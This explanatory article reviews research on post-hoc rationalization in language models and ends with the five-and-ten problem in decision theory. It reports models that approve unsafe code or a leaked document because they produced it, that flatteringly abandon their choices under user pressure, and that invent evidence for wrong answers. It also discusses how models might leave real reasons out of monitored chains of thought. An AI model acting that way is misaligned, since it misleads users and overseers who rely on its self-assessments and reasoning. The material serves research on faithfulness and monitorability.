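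The results for reasoning models are also inconsistent. When Cox and colleagues repeated their experiment on GPT-OSS-20B, they could clearly read the early answer only on the anachronism questions, and even there steering flipped hardly more answers than random vectors did. They suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write. Yet Esakkiraja and colleagues reversed up to 79% of decisions in two other reasoning models. They left GPT-OSS-20B out of their steering experiments because it sends each token through only some of its components, which they thought would require a different technique. Steering may therefore have failed on GPT-OSS-20B because the method doesn't suit the model, rather than because of how the model reaches its answers.

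## What happens when a model sees its own earlier choice

Researchers can also test the effect of a choice without changing a model's activations. They ask a question, record the answer, and ask again with that answer either visible or hidden. A visible answer is part of the text the model reads, unlike the pre-committed answers that probes detect. If having chosen an option makes the model favor it, the model should repeat its first answer more often when that answer is visible, even though seeing it adds no information about the question.

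Choice-supportive bias is people's tendency to rate an option higher because they have already chosen it. According to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, people report liking an option more after selecting it and liking the rejected one less, although some research disputes this. *Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025) credits Zhuang and colleagues with identifying the bias in language models. The models invented details in favour of options they had chosen and distorted their ratings of neutral features.

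### The city latitude experiment

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes was correct for a city, such as 16.8 or 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model answered with a letter and no reasoning, and was right about three-quarters of the time.

Gemma then saw the question again, together with its reply. In half of the trials, the researchers replaced the letter in that reply with "xx". They also showed Gemma advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy between 50% and 100%. They had invented this adviser, so they could choose whether its answer agreed with Gemma's first answer, contradicted it or was blank. Gemma then gave a final answer. It answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

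Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and in 13.1% when it was visible. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer but changed about 12% of hidden ones, a figure inferred from the averages. When the advice contradicted the first answer, Gemma changed 85.0% of hidden answers and 39.2% of visible ones.

A visible answer also made Gemma overconfident, raising its confidence in that answer by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. With no advice and the answer hidden, its confidence was on average almost exactly as high as it should have been.

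The rise in confidence adds less evidence than it seems to, because it measures nearly the same thing as the rate of changed answers. Kumaran and colleagues calculate confidence from the probabilities of the letters "a" and "b" just after the words "My final answer is:", so a rise means that the model has become more likely to write the same letter again. Neither figure shows separately that the model rates the option more highly.

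Three other models gave similar results. For the two from OpenAI, GPT-4o and the early reasoning model o1-preview, the researchers moved the options closer together to keep the questions difficult.

| Model | Drop in changed answers when the first is visible | Changed after contrary advice, first answer hidden | Changed after contrary advice, first answer visible | Rise in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
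| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 points | 85.0% | 39.2% | 0.21 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 points | 73.8% | 39.2% | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 points | 87.9% | 83.8% | 0.14 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 points | 81.8% | 36.2% | not available |

A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed with it (47.2%) than when the adviser disagreed (33.7%). The researchers concluded that the model could not follow the advice and did not analyse it further.

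The result for o1-preview is harder to call a bias. Later prompts normally leave out a reasoning model's chain of thought, so the visible answer may summarize work that o1-preview can no longer read, which would be a good reason to keep that answer. This doesn't apply to Gemma, which wrote no reasoning for its answer to summarize.

### Does it matter whose answer it is?

The model might be copying the letter without considering the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked which of two numbers was even, and in some trials replaced the model's correct answer with the wrong one. The model changed the planted wrong answer 74.5% of the time and its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, so it was not copying blindly. But a model that rejects an obvious mistake about even numbers might still copy its earlier answer when it is unsure, as it can be about a latitude.

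Another control used invented cities and listed all 400 latitudes in the prompt, so the model did not have to rely on memory. It still changed only 17.2% of visible answers, compared with 33.2% of hidden ones.

In the most informative control, the prompt stated that the first answer came from another language model of similar size. The model changed 31.3% of hidden answers and 33.2% of visible ones, so the effect disappeared. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on the answer being the model's own. However, the prompt also stated that the other model's accuracy was unknown, and invited the model to change "the original answer of LLM 1". This may have made the answer seem less reliable to the model, as well as less its own. The results for the other models don't include this control.

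### Too much weight on contrary advice

The same models that stuck to their visible answers also gave too much weight to contrary advice. Let *p* be a model's confidence in its first answer and *a* the adviser's accuracy. If the adviser picks the other option, probability theory gives the new confidence as

*p*(1 − *a*) / [*p*(1 − *a*) + (1 − *p*)*a*].

If *p* is 0.8 and *a* is 0.7, the result is 0.63, so the model should keep its answer. In general, it should switch only when *a* is greater than *p*. An adviser who is right 50% of the time on questions with two options provides no information. Yet when its first answer was hidden, Gemma 3 12B switched more than half the time after such advice unless its confidence was above 0.77. For an adviser with 70% accuracy, the threshold was 0.96, when it should have been 0.7.

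With the first answer hidden, contrary advice lowered Gemma's confidence 2.6 times as much as it should have, while supporting advice raised it only 1.1 times as much. Kumaran and colleagues describe this as oversensitivity to criticism, but in these trials the model could not see that the advice contradicted its earlier answer. When the answer was visible, contrary advice still had twice the effect it should have had, after a correction for the boost in confidence from seeing the answer. The researchers suggest that training on human approval may make models too deferential.

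Which tendency is stronger depends on the model. Without advice, GPT-4o changed its earlier answer in 0.7% of trials when the answer was visible and in 35.2% when it was hidden. This difference almost disappeared when an adviser disagreed with the answer.

### Models that rate their own work

A rating is a better test of whether an option looks better, because it doesn't involve repeating the earlier answer. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate code and other actions for correctness or risk. Models tended to rate the same work as more correct and less risky when it appeared in their own earlier turn than when it appeared in the user's message. In one setting, this made a model five times as likely to approve unsafe code, which the researchers had induced by planting misleading comments in the files. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of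 leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had apparently just leaked the document itself.

The bias raised the ratings of bad work more than those of good work. In one test, when a model rated code in a fresh conversation, its ratings separated patches that passed their tests from those that failed with an AUC of 0.99. The AUC fell to 0.92 when the model rated a patch it had written in the previous turn, and to 0.89 when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. Allowing a model to reason more did not consistently reduce the bias.

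The bias was usually strongest when the model had actually written the work, and it often vanished when another model had. Telling a model in the user's message that it had written a patch typically moved the average rating by less than half a point out of ten. This is compatible with the control in the latitude experiment that used another model's name, since telling a model that the work is someone else's may remove the bias even if telling it that the work is its own doesn't create it.

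Khullar and colleagues also ran a multiple-choice version, in which the model rated every option, chose one and then rated them all again. Models raised their ratings of the option they had chosen. Of the experiments described here, this one comes closest to showing the inference "I chose this, so it must be better", although the ratings could change without the models stating that inference.

### Choice blindness in people

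In the latitude experiment, the model saw either its real answer or no answer. Psychologists have shown people a false record of their choice. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter used a card trick to hand the person the photograph they had not chosen, then asked them to explain their choice.

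Participants objected at the time in only 13% of 354 such trials. The researchers call this choice blindness. Participants' explanations were as confident, detailed and emotional as those for choices nobody had switched. Some participants cited features that only the rejected face had, which could not have been their reasons for choosing. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, as when someone said they had chosen a solemn woman for her smile.

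People who don't object to a switched choice may still have noticed the switch. In *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025) measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise, in two experiments with 64 people. Participants' pupils widened when the wrong picture appeared, whether or not they mentioned it. People also failed to report switches that they had noticed. Grassi and colleagues think participants may hesitate to contradict the experimenter, or may not care enough about the choice to argue. Either could lead someone to defend a choice they know is wrong.

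In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) repeated the test with 50 people who compared pairs of AI responses, a task that companies use to collect training data. They objected to 9% of the 200 switches. But 34.5% of their explanations matched the response they had chosen, and 21% matched the substitute. Most of the rest were too vague to match either.

### Models that accept a choice they did not make

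Wu then tested fifteen language models on 200 pairs of responses. Each model chose the better response and gave its reasons. In the next message, Wu calmly thanked the model for preferring the response it had rejected and asked what made that response stronger. Nine models almost always objected, accepting the false claim in at most 1.5% of cases. The other six accepted it in 4.1% to 33.0% of cases.

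In a pilot, DeepSeek-V3 caught 99 of 100 such false claims. In the one case it missed, it completely reversed its argument. It had first chosen response B because B tried to steer the conversation towards practical steps, and it had called response A unhelpful and repetitive. After the user congratulated it on choosing A, it wrote that A was clear and relevant and directly answered the request, and that B introduced a confusing tangent. The responses had not changed, but the model now treated B's attempt to redirect the conversation as B's main fault instead of its main strength.

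Some models accepted the false claim far more often when their reasons were removed from the first reply. With only the label of the chosen response left, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%. The rate rose significantly in four of the fifteen models, while six still objected almost every time and one showed the opposite pattern. Wu concludes that some models detect the error by comparing the claim with their earlier text, without really knowing their own preferences.

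This differs somewhat from the blindness that Johansson and colleagues describe, because the label recording DeepSeek-R1's true choice was still in the conversation. The model accepted the user's version anyway about half the time. It may have overlooked the label, or followed the user despite it. The user had also asked for the strengths of a particular response, and a model can list those without believing that it ever preferred that response. This is harder to do without an obvious contradiction when the model's first reply contains several sentences against that response.

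Wu also found that models accepted the false claim more often when their first preference disagreed with the human annotator's choice. Wu called these preferences weak, but disagreement with an annotator does not measure the model's own uncertainty.

In another condition, the user described the choice correctly but called the other response much better and asked the model to reconsider. The median rate of giving way was 91.4% across the thirteen models with usable data. Many models that corrected a false statement about their choice therefore abandoned that choice when the user disagreed with it.

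### Defending a wrong first answer

The earliest experiments on this problem used models that answered first and explained afterwards. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 yes-or-no questions that were too hard to answer in one step, such as whether 9677 is prime. GPT-4 wrongly answered no and gave 13 × 745 = 9677 as its explanation, but the product is 9685. When the researchers asked separately whether 13 divides 9677, GPT-4 correctly answered no.

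Zhang and colleagues collected such errors from 1,500 questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. GPT-4 began with "yes" or "no" over 95% of the time, and when it was wrong, it always went on to justify its answer. For example, once it had denied that 9677 was prime, it had to either retract its answer or invent a factorization. In separate conversations, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 recognised 87%, so many of these errors were not due to a simple lack of knowledge.

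Asking the models to think step by step cut the error rate to zero on the senator questions, to 10% or less on the prime questions, and to 30% or less on the flight questions. But an early false step could still lead to more, and about 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained such errors.

Later work finds the same pattern in longer texts. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how many times as likely an unsupported claim was after another unsupported claim as after a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 1.71 in one with 8 billion parameters. Larger models made fewer unsupported claims, but the ones they made were more clustered. The rate after a supported claim fell from 74% to 29%, which implies that the rate after an unsupported one fell from about 80% to 50%.

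Whether reasoning solves the problem seems to depend on where the mistake is. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that models made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones, and that larger models did not avoid this. Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. They could work through each step afresh before replying.

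Models have more trouble recovering when the mistake is inside their reasoning. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) inserted wrong thoughts into models' reasoning, followed by a sentence telling the model to wait and think again. That sentence helped, but accuracy still reached at most about half its normal level. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on visual puzzles meant to tell humans from bots, and found that failures began with a single wrong belief in the first steps, such as a misread screen. More than four-fifths of the reasoning then built on that belief. Models sometimes worked out the correct solution but then returned to the first belief and invented evidence for it.

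### Consistency, deference or a second look?

A model that keeps its answer may have reconsidered the question and reached the same conclusion. This can't explain the latitude results, because the model has the same chance to reconsider when its answer is hidden. Honest reconsideration could explain some of the reversals under pressure, since it is often debatable which of two responses is better. But a reversal rate above 90% is too high to explain this way, given that the user offered only an opinion.

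Deference to the user explains those reversals better, and probably much of the false agreement in Wu's main experiment. But it doesn't explain why Gemma never changed a visible answer when it received no advice. In those trials nobody had expressed a view, and the prompt invited the model to change its answer whether or not it could see that answer.

A third possibility is that models tend to continue whatever is already in the text. *Contextual Drag* (2026) found that failed attempts in a prompt made similar errors more likely in new solutions, even when a label marked the attempts as incorrect. The effect was weaker in leading models. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that seven open models became more confident after seeing an answer in the conversation, even a wrong one. More than 75% of their wrong answers to hard science questions then repeated a mistake that the user or the model had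 already made. Both results could occur even if the model didn't rate the earlier answer highly.

Psychologists have argued over this explanation. In *Kernels of Selfhood*, Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write an essay for or against Vladimir Putin and then rate him. Its ratings moved towards the essay's position, even though the researchers told it to ignore the essay and rely on its broad knowledge. The shift was larger when they had told GPT-4o that it was free to choose which essay to write. In people, a larger shift after a free choice suggests a need to justify one's own choices, and Lehr and colleagues argue that GPT-4o has something analogous.

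Cummins, Elson and Hussey (2025), in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant*, found that the ratings also shifted when the user supplied the essay, so the model can be influenced by text it didn't write. But they repeated only the first of the two original experiments, and that one did not compare free choice with an order. In *Reply to Cummins et al* (2025), Lehr and colleagues maintain that new data refute the criticism. Their original figures suggest that both sides are partly right. About three-quarters of the shift, relative to the control essays, occurred even when the model was ordered to write the essay. Free choice added the rest, and differences in essay quality, as rated by a separate model, did not explain that addition.

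The length of the earlier text may explain why authorship matters much less in one experiment than in another. An essay contains arguments that can influence a model whoever wrote them, but when the earlier text is a single letter, the model can only consider who wrote it.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that models defend their mistakes because training teaches them to continue a text consistently. Writers seldom contradict what they have just written, so a model that has learned this pattern will tend to repeat its own answer but not another model's. This could explain the whole latitude effect even if the model's assessment of the two options never changes. It explains the multiple-choice ratings less naturally, because the model rated an option, chose it, and then rated it higher, whereas consistency with the first rating would have kept the second one the same.

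## How training affects whether the answer comes first

Training may also explain why models write reasoning for answers they already have. In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a large amount of human text. In much of that text, its authors argue for views they held before they started writing. A lawyer knows which side a brief has to support, and a textbook author knows the solution before setting out the steps. They still put the reasons before the conclusion, and they usually leave out the attempts that failed.

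A model can better predict the next words of such an argument if it can guess the conclusion, so pretraining probably encourages models to work out the conclusion early. It is hard to say how much this contributes to post-hoc rationalization, since every large language model learns from such text.

*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) describes a common way to produce a reasoning model. Developers continue training a language model on long chains of thought, then use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. In that second stage, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, and correct attempts become more likely. If the reward depends only on the final answer, a chain of thought that derives the correct answer, 42, gets the same reward as one that starts with a lucky guess of 42 and then justifies it.

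Such a reward still favours real reasoning when the model's first guess is usually wrong. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) reports that Qwen-7B solved 16.8% of the competition problems in MATH when it answered directly and 84.3% when it reasoned first. On the school science questions in ARC-Challenge, it scored 90.5% either way. A model that only defended its first guess would therefore lose most of its reward on MATH and none on ARC-Challenge.

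Developers can also change the reasoning without scoring it. They often train a model to write final replies that score well with a preference model, which predicts what people will like. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that this could affect the reasoning too, because the model uses some of the same weights to write both. Researchers have found that reinforcement learning increases motivated reasoning when the behaviour it rewarded conflicts with later instructions.

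### Writing the reasoning for a known answer

Some training data consists of reasoning that a model wrote after seeing the answer. Correct answers are plentiful, but few come with a record of how anyone reached them. In reverse chain-of-thought generation, developers give a model a question and its answer and have it write reasoning that leads from one to the other. They then use this reasoning to train a model that will have to answer questions without being shown the answers.

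The method goes back to the rationalization step of STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), which Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2022. A model first attempts each problem unaided, and STaR adds its reasoning to the training data if the answer is correct. If the answer is wrong, the model receives the correct answer as a hint and tries again. If the new reasoning ends in the correct answer, STaR adds it to the training data without the hint, as though the model had solved the problem alone. This lets the model learn from problems it can't yet solve.

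Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* that this training doesn't match how the model is later used. The reasoning R in the training text is generated from both the question Q and the answer A, with distribution P(R | Q, A), but the trained model has to generate reasoning from the question alone, with distribution P(R | Q). They argue that the model learns a direct, confident style of reasoning with little exploration, which suits only a writer who already knows the answer.

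They measure how much the reasoning depends on the visible answer at three levels. One is *lexical anchoring*, the share of the answer's content words that also appear in the reasoning. It ignores words already in the question and gives rare words more weight.

*Trajectory anchoring* measures how much easier the reasoning is to predict for a model that can see the answer. If H is the model's uncertainty about the next token, then

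trajectory anchoring = average over all tokens of [H(without A) − H(with A)].

Suppose that without the answer, two next tokens are equally likely, which is an uncertainty of 1 bit. If giving the model the answer makes one of them 90% likely, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits, and this token contributes 0.53 bits to the score. Reasoning can score highly even if it never mentions the answer.

*Probabilistic anchoring* measures how much easier the answer is to predict for a model that has read the reasoning. If ℓ is the average log-probability of the answer's tokens, then

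probabilistic anchoring = [ℓ(A | Q, R) − ℓ(A | Q)] / −ℓ(A | Q),

with results below 0 counted as 0. If the reasoning raises the typical probability of each token from 1/16 to 1/4, ℓ rises from −4 to −2 and the score is 0.5.

Genuine reasoning also scores above zero, because a valid derivation makes its conclusion easier to predict. Peng and colleagues therefore rescale the scores using reference texts. Reasoning that a model wrote without seeing the answer sets the low end of the scale, and the answer itself, pasted in place of the reasoning, sets the high end.

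### Why hiding the answer works poorly

An obvious remedy is to tell the model not to use the answer. Peng and colleagues tested two versions of this on questions from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots. In the first, they instructed the model to reason step by step and not to reveal the answer until the end. In the second, they added threats. Qwen3-4B-Thinking, a small reasoning model, wrote the chains of thought. In the table, a lower score means less dependence on the answer, and the last column gives the share of chains that fell in the lower half of the scale for both trajectory and probabilistic anchoring.

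| Method | Lexical | Trajectory | Probabilistic | Low on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect the question to the answer | 41.9 | 47.5 | 52.3 | 38.0% |
| Hide the answer until the end | 40.2 | 52.5 | 50.6 | 36.7% |
| Hide the answer, with threats | 40.5 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 36.1% |
| Write a skeleton first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 | 54.8% |

Telling the model to hide the answer slightly reduced the overlap in words, but it made the choice of each token depend more on the answer. Peng and colleagues compare this to the psychological finding that people told not to think of a white bear have more trouble avoiding the thought. A model has to keep track of the answer to keep it out of its text.

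However, the instruction asked the model to conceal the answer rather than set it aside and solve the problem afresh, and a model that conceals an answer would probably keep using it. The effect is also modest. Trajectory anchoring rose by about a tenth, and the share of chains in the last column fell by less than two percentage points. The evidence that the instruction fails to help is therefore stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

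Their own remedy has the model write a skeleton before the full reasoning. The skeleton is a list of steps, each with a label such as planning, inference or backtracking and a short summary that gives no values. A step might read "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". The model can see the answer throughout, but it writes the reasoning by following a skeleton that doesn't state it. All three scores fell by a fifth to a third, though 45% of the chains still scored high on at least one of the two deeper measures.

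Models sometimes left out the labels or put details of the answer in the skeleton. In a distilled version of the method, the researchers first trained a teacher model to write in this format reliably, then used its output as training data.

### What the trained models can do

Peng and colleagues next trained several models on reverse reasoning for 100,000 questions. These are the scores for Qwen3-8B on ArenaHard, which consists of difficult open-ended requests, MultiChallenge, which tests long conversations, and two sets of problems unlike the training data:

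| Training data | ArenaHard | MultiChallenge | GPQA-Diamond | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | not given | not given | 58.1 | 70.0 |
| Ordinary reverse reasoning | 50.8 | 38.2 | 49.5 | 33.3 |
| Hidden answer, with threats | 52.8 | 33.0 | 51.2 | 33.3 |
| Skeleton | 56.3 | 39.4 | 53.2 | 40.0 |
| Skeleton, distilled | 59.5 | 41.2 | 56.6 | 44.2 |

Distilled skeletons did best among the training methods, but on AIME they recovered only about 30% of what the model had lost through ordinary reverse reasoning. The larger Qwen3-32B fell from 73.3 to 56.7 on AIME with ordinary reverse reasoning and reached 59.2 with distilled skeletons.

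The researchers take the collapse on AIME as a sign that rationalized reasoning teaches harmful habits. But they note that the training questions contained little competition mathematics, and a model can lose skill at mathematics just from further training on other things. A comparison with forward reasoning, on a smaller set of 16,000 questions, suggests much less harm. Models trained on reasoning that the teacher wrote without the answer scored 45.2 on ArenaHard, and those trained on ordinary reverse reasoning scored 44.0. Skeletons raised the reverse-reasoning score to 48.2, and distilled skeletons raised it to 55.1.

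These scores measure how well the trained models answer, not when they choose their answers. Reverse reasoning could plausibly encourage early choices, because a model that imitates a one-sided argument needs a conclusion to argue for. Researchers could test this by applying forced answering or probes to models trained on the two kinds of data.

Developers could instead reward reasoning for its connection to the answer. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) reward a model for reasoning that is informative about its own output, and report that this makes the reasoning more relevant to the final answer. Lowering probabilistic anchoring does nearly the opposite, because it penalizes reasoning that makes the answer easy to predict. Bakker and Anwar want a monitor to be able to foresee what a model will do, while Peng and colleagues want training text that a model could have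 written without the answer. But rewarding informativeness cannot by itself remove post-hoc rationalization, because a model that settles on B and then argues only for B still produces reasoning that predicts its answer perfectly.

### Instruction-tuned, reasoning and distilled models

If training matters, models with different training should depend on their reasoning to different degrees. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compares three kinds of model. Instruction-tuned models have been trained to follow requests but have no special training in long reasoning. Distilled models have learned to reason by imitating the chains of thought of another, usually stronger, model. The third kind are reasoning models that were not distilled. The tasks involve "soft" reasoning, such as analytical and commonsense questions, on which a chain of thought often improves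 accuracy little or even lowers it.

The distilled models relied heavily on their chains of thought, while the instruction-tuned and reasoning models often wrote theirs after settling on an answer. So training a model to reason at length does not ensure that its answers depend on the reasoning. Perhaps distilled models depend more on their reasoning because they have learned to write the arguments of a more capable model, and can work out conclusions step by step that they could not reach directly. Size might also contribute, since smaller models tend to settle on their answers later.

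This result can be reconciled with the concern about reverse reasoning. Distilled models also learn from text that another model wrote, but in ordinary distillation the teacher doesn't see the answer in advance, so its text can include false starts and changes of mind that the student learns to use.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that a chain of thought can influence a model's answer without faithfully reflecting how the model reached it. So the distilled models' heavy reliance on their chain of thought doesn't mean that it is faithful.

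### Solving more problems without writing

Late 2026 research suggests that models can answer a growing number of questions without written reasoning. The OpenAI study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026) traced this ability to pretraining and network design. Models with lower perplexity after pretraining reasoned better without a chain of thought, and some architectural changes also helped.

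Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token in a text. If *p* is the probability that the model gave to each token that actually came next, then

log-perplexity = average of −log *p*.

A perplexity of 4 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, which comes later in training. A model can therefore become better at answering directly before anyone trains it to reason at length. This fits an earlier OpenAI study, *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which found that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to make models much harder to monitor through their reasoning.

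Wang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning can make models better at controlling what their chains of thought contain, as can training on text that other models wrote. A model with this ability could more easily leave the real reason for an answer out of its chain of thought, though it wouldn't necessarily do so.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. These figures come from text in OpenAI's codebase, so the trend on other text may differ. The Chinese news outlet Ifeng, in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra, without written working, solved problems that would take a strong mathematics student about 40 minutes. The hardest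 problems that earlier models could solve this way would take such a student about 6 minutes.

A model's accuracy without reasoning limits how often a correct answer can have come first. Let *q* be the model's accuracy when it answers directly and *p* its accuracy when it reasons, and assume that the direct answer is the one it was set to give. Then

share of correct answers that could have come first ≤ *q* / *p*.

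For Qwen-7B on MATH, the limit is 16.8 / 84.3, or about 20%. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* gives scores of 74.1% and 78.7% on MMLU, so the limit there is about 94%. The limit rises with *q*, so post-hoc rationalization becomes possible on problems that once required written reasoning.

The limit doesn't measure how often models choose first. A model that could have answered directly may still work through the problem and change its answer if it finds a mistake. A model can also choose a wrong answer first, and the formula leaves those cases out. People also give more capable models harder work, so the share of real tasks that a model can complete without writing may not rise as quickly as its scores on a fixed test. For example, a model that has to repair a large program can't predict at the start which of its changes will pass the tests.

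## The five-and-ten problem and its proof

The five-and-ten problem arose from attempts to write programs that choose an action by proving theorems about its consequences. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) use it to illustrate a difficulty for any embedded agent, meaning one that is part of the world it reasons about. Someone playing a video game is outside the game, so they can treat the score as depending on which buttons they press and compare the scores that different presses would bring. An embedded agent's own decision is one of the facts about its world, and if the agent knows enough about itself, it may be able to deduce that decision before it acts. It is then unclear what the agent should believe about the actions it won't take.

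### The agent and the universe

An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent and its surroundings as two short programs. In this paraphrase, A is the agent's action and U is the number of dollars it gets:

```
Agent:
    For a long time, look for proofs of sentences like
        "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y",
        where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
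    If you find such a proof with x greater than y, take 5.
    Otherwise, take 10.
```

Universe:
    If A = 10, pay 10.
    If A = 5, pay 5.
```

The agent can read both programs, including its own, because a program can contain a full description of itself. It takes the 5 if it proves that the 5 pays more, and otherwise it takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it always finds such a proof and takes the 5, even though the proof seems impossible because the universe pays exactly what the agent takes.

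### The "if" of classical logic

The agent's sentences use "if" as classical logic does. There, "if X then Y" is false only when X is true and Y is false, and it is true in every other case. Suppose the agent takes the 5. Then both of these sentences are true:

- If the agent takes the 10, it gets 10.
- If the agent takes the 10, it gets 0.

The two sentences don't contradict each other, because both apply only if the agent takes the 10, and it takes the 5. Logicians call such sentences vacuously true.

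In everyday speech, "if you had taken the 10, you would have got nothing" is a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened in a situation that did not occur, and here it is false. The agent has no separate way to express counterfactuals, so it uses the logical "if" instead. This works for the action it takes, because the condition is then true and the sentence is true only if the stated payoff is correct. For any other action the condition is false, which makes the sentence true whatever payoff it states.

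### Löb's theorem

The proof relies on a theorem that Martin Löb published in 1955. It concerns formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers. Because numbers can encode programs and proofs, such a system can prove statements about what a program will do, and even about what the system itself can prove. If □P means "P is provable", the theorem is

□(□P → P) → □P.

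In words, if the system can prove that a proof of P would make P true, then it can prove P.

According to the theorem, the system can prove □P → P only for sentences P that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because □P → P means only that if the system can prove P, then P is true, and one might expect a good system to be able to prove that for every P. For example, let P be "0 = 1". If the system could prove "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", it could also prove that 0 = 1, so a consistent system can't prove even this statement about itself.

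Most sentences about numbers are true or false regardless of what anyone proves, but an agent that acts on its proofs can make a sentence true by proving it. Löb's theorem then affects what the agent does.

### The proof, line by line

Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes 5 it gets 5, and if it takes 10 it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P is provable.
2. The agent searches for long enough to find a proof. According to P, the 5 pays more than the 10, so the agent takes the 5.
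3. The universe pays 5 to an agent that takes the 5, so the first half of P is true.
4. The agent does not take the 10. The condition in the second half of P is therefore false, which makes the second half true.
5. Both halves are true, so P is true. This means that if P is provable, then P is true.
6. Lines 1 to 5 use only the text of the two programs, so the agent's formal system can go through the same reasoning. It can therefore prove □P → P.
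7. By Löb's theorem, P is provable.
8. The agent finds a proof and takes the 5.

The proof uses the assumption in line 1 only to derive the conditional statement in line 5, and line 7 then follows by Löb's theorem. The argument is therefore not circular, even though line 1 assumes what line 7 establishes.

Everything the agent proves is true. The sentence "if the agent takes 10 it gets 0" is true because the agent takes the 5, and the agent takes the 5 because it has proved that sentence. Demski and Garrabrant call this a *spurious proof*. They use *spurious counterfactual* more generally for the same fault in agents that don't rely on proofs, where the agent assigns an action a low value only because it will not take that action.

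The agent expects $5 and gets $5, so checking its beliefs against its experience would not reveal the mistake. In this case the longer search causes the mistake, because an agent that gave up after a few steps would find no proof and take the $10 by default.

Line 2 assumes that the agent can find a proof of P if one exists. But every proof of P might be too long for the agent to find, and then P's provability would not affect what the agent does. A version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length solves this problem, provided that the limit is high enough.

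*Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem*, a forum post, reduces the agent's rule to "if I can prove I will take the $5, I take the $5". A proof that the agent will take the $5 would then make it do so, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. This argument doesn't use the payoffs. If the programmer replaced "take the $5" with any other action, however harmful, the same rule would make the agent do that instead.

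An informal version of the argument does not use Löb's theorem. In the wiki entry *5-and-10*, an agent supposes that it will take the $5, remembers that it always maximizes money, and infers that $5 must be the larger amount. This version is closest to "I will choose this, so it must be better". The agent uses its own competence as evidence about the options while it is still deciding, although it is competent only if it decides well. *A possible resolution to spurious counterfactuals* identifies the error as treating the act of choosing as information about what the choice is worth.

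### Does the agent find the right proof first?

Another forum post, *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, objects to line 2. Even if a proof of P exists, the agent might not act on it, because it might first find a proof that the 10 pays more. To rule this out, the agent's formal system would have to prove that no such proof comes earlier in the search.

This is a fair objection to many agents, but not to the program above. If that program finds a proof in which the 10 pays more, it ignores the proof and keeps searching. Only a proof that favours the 5 can end the search early, and the agent then takes the 5. The post anticipates this answer and calls such an agent uninteresting because its design dooms it to take the 5. Demski and Garrabrant partly accept this, admitting that they "slightly cheated" by making the 10 the default and the 5 the action that requires a proof.

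They also consider an agent that treats the two bills alike. It looks for a proof of what both actions yield, then takes the action with the higher proven payoff. If it tries short proofs first, it takes the 10, because the proof that each bill pays its face value is very short. But this depends on the universe being simple. If the universe runs a long calculation before it pays, a genuine proof has to follow that calculation, while a spurious proof can skip it, so the agent may find the spurious proof first.

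### How researchers found the problem

*What a reduction of “could” could look like* (Slepnev, 2010) describes a more successful predecessor of this agent, meant to explain how a completely predictable program could still consider several options. The earlier agent looks for proofs, up to some maximum length, of sentences such as "if I take this action, I get this much", then takes the action with the highest payoff it has found.

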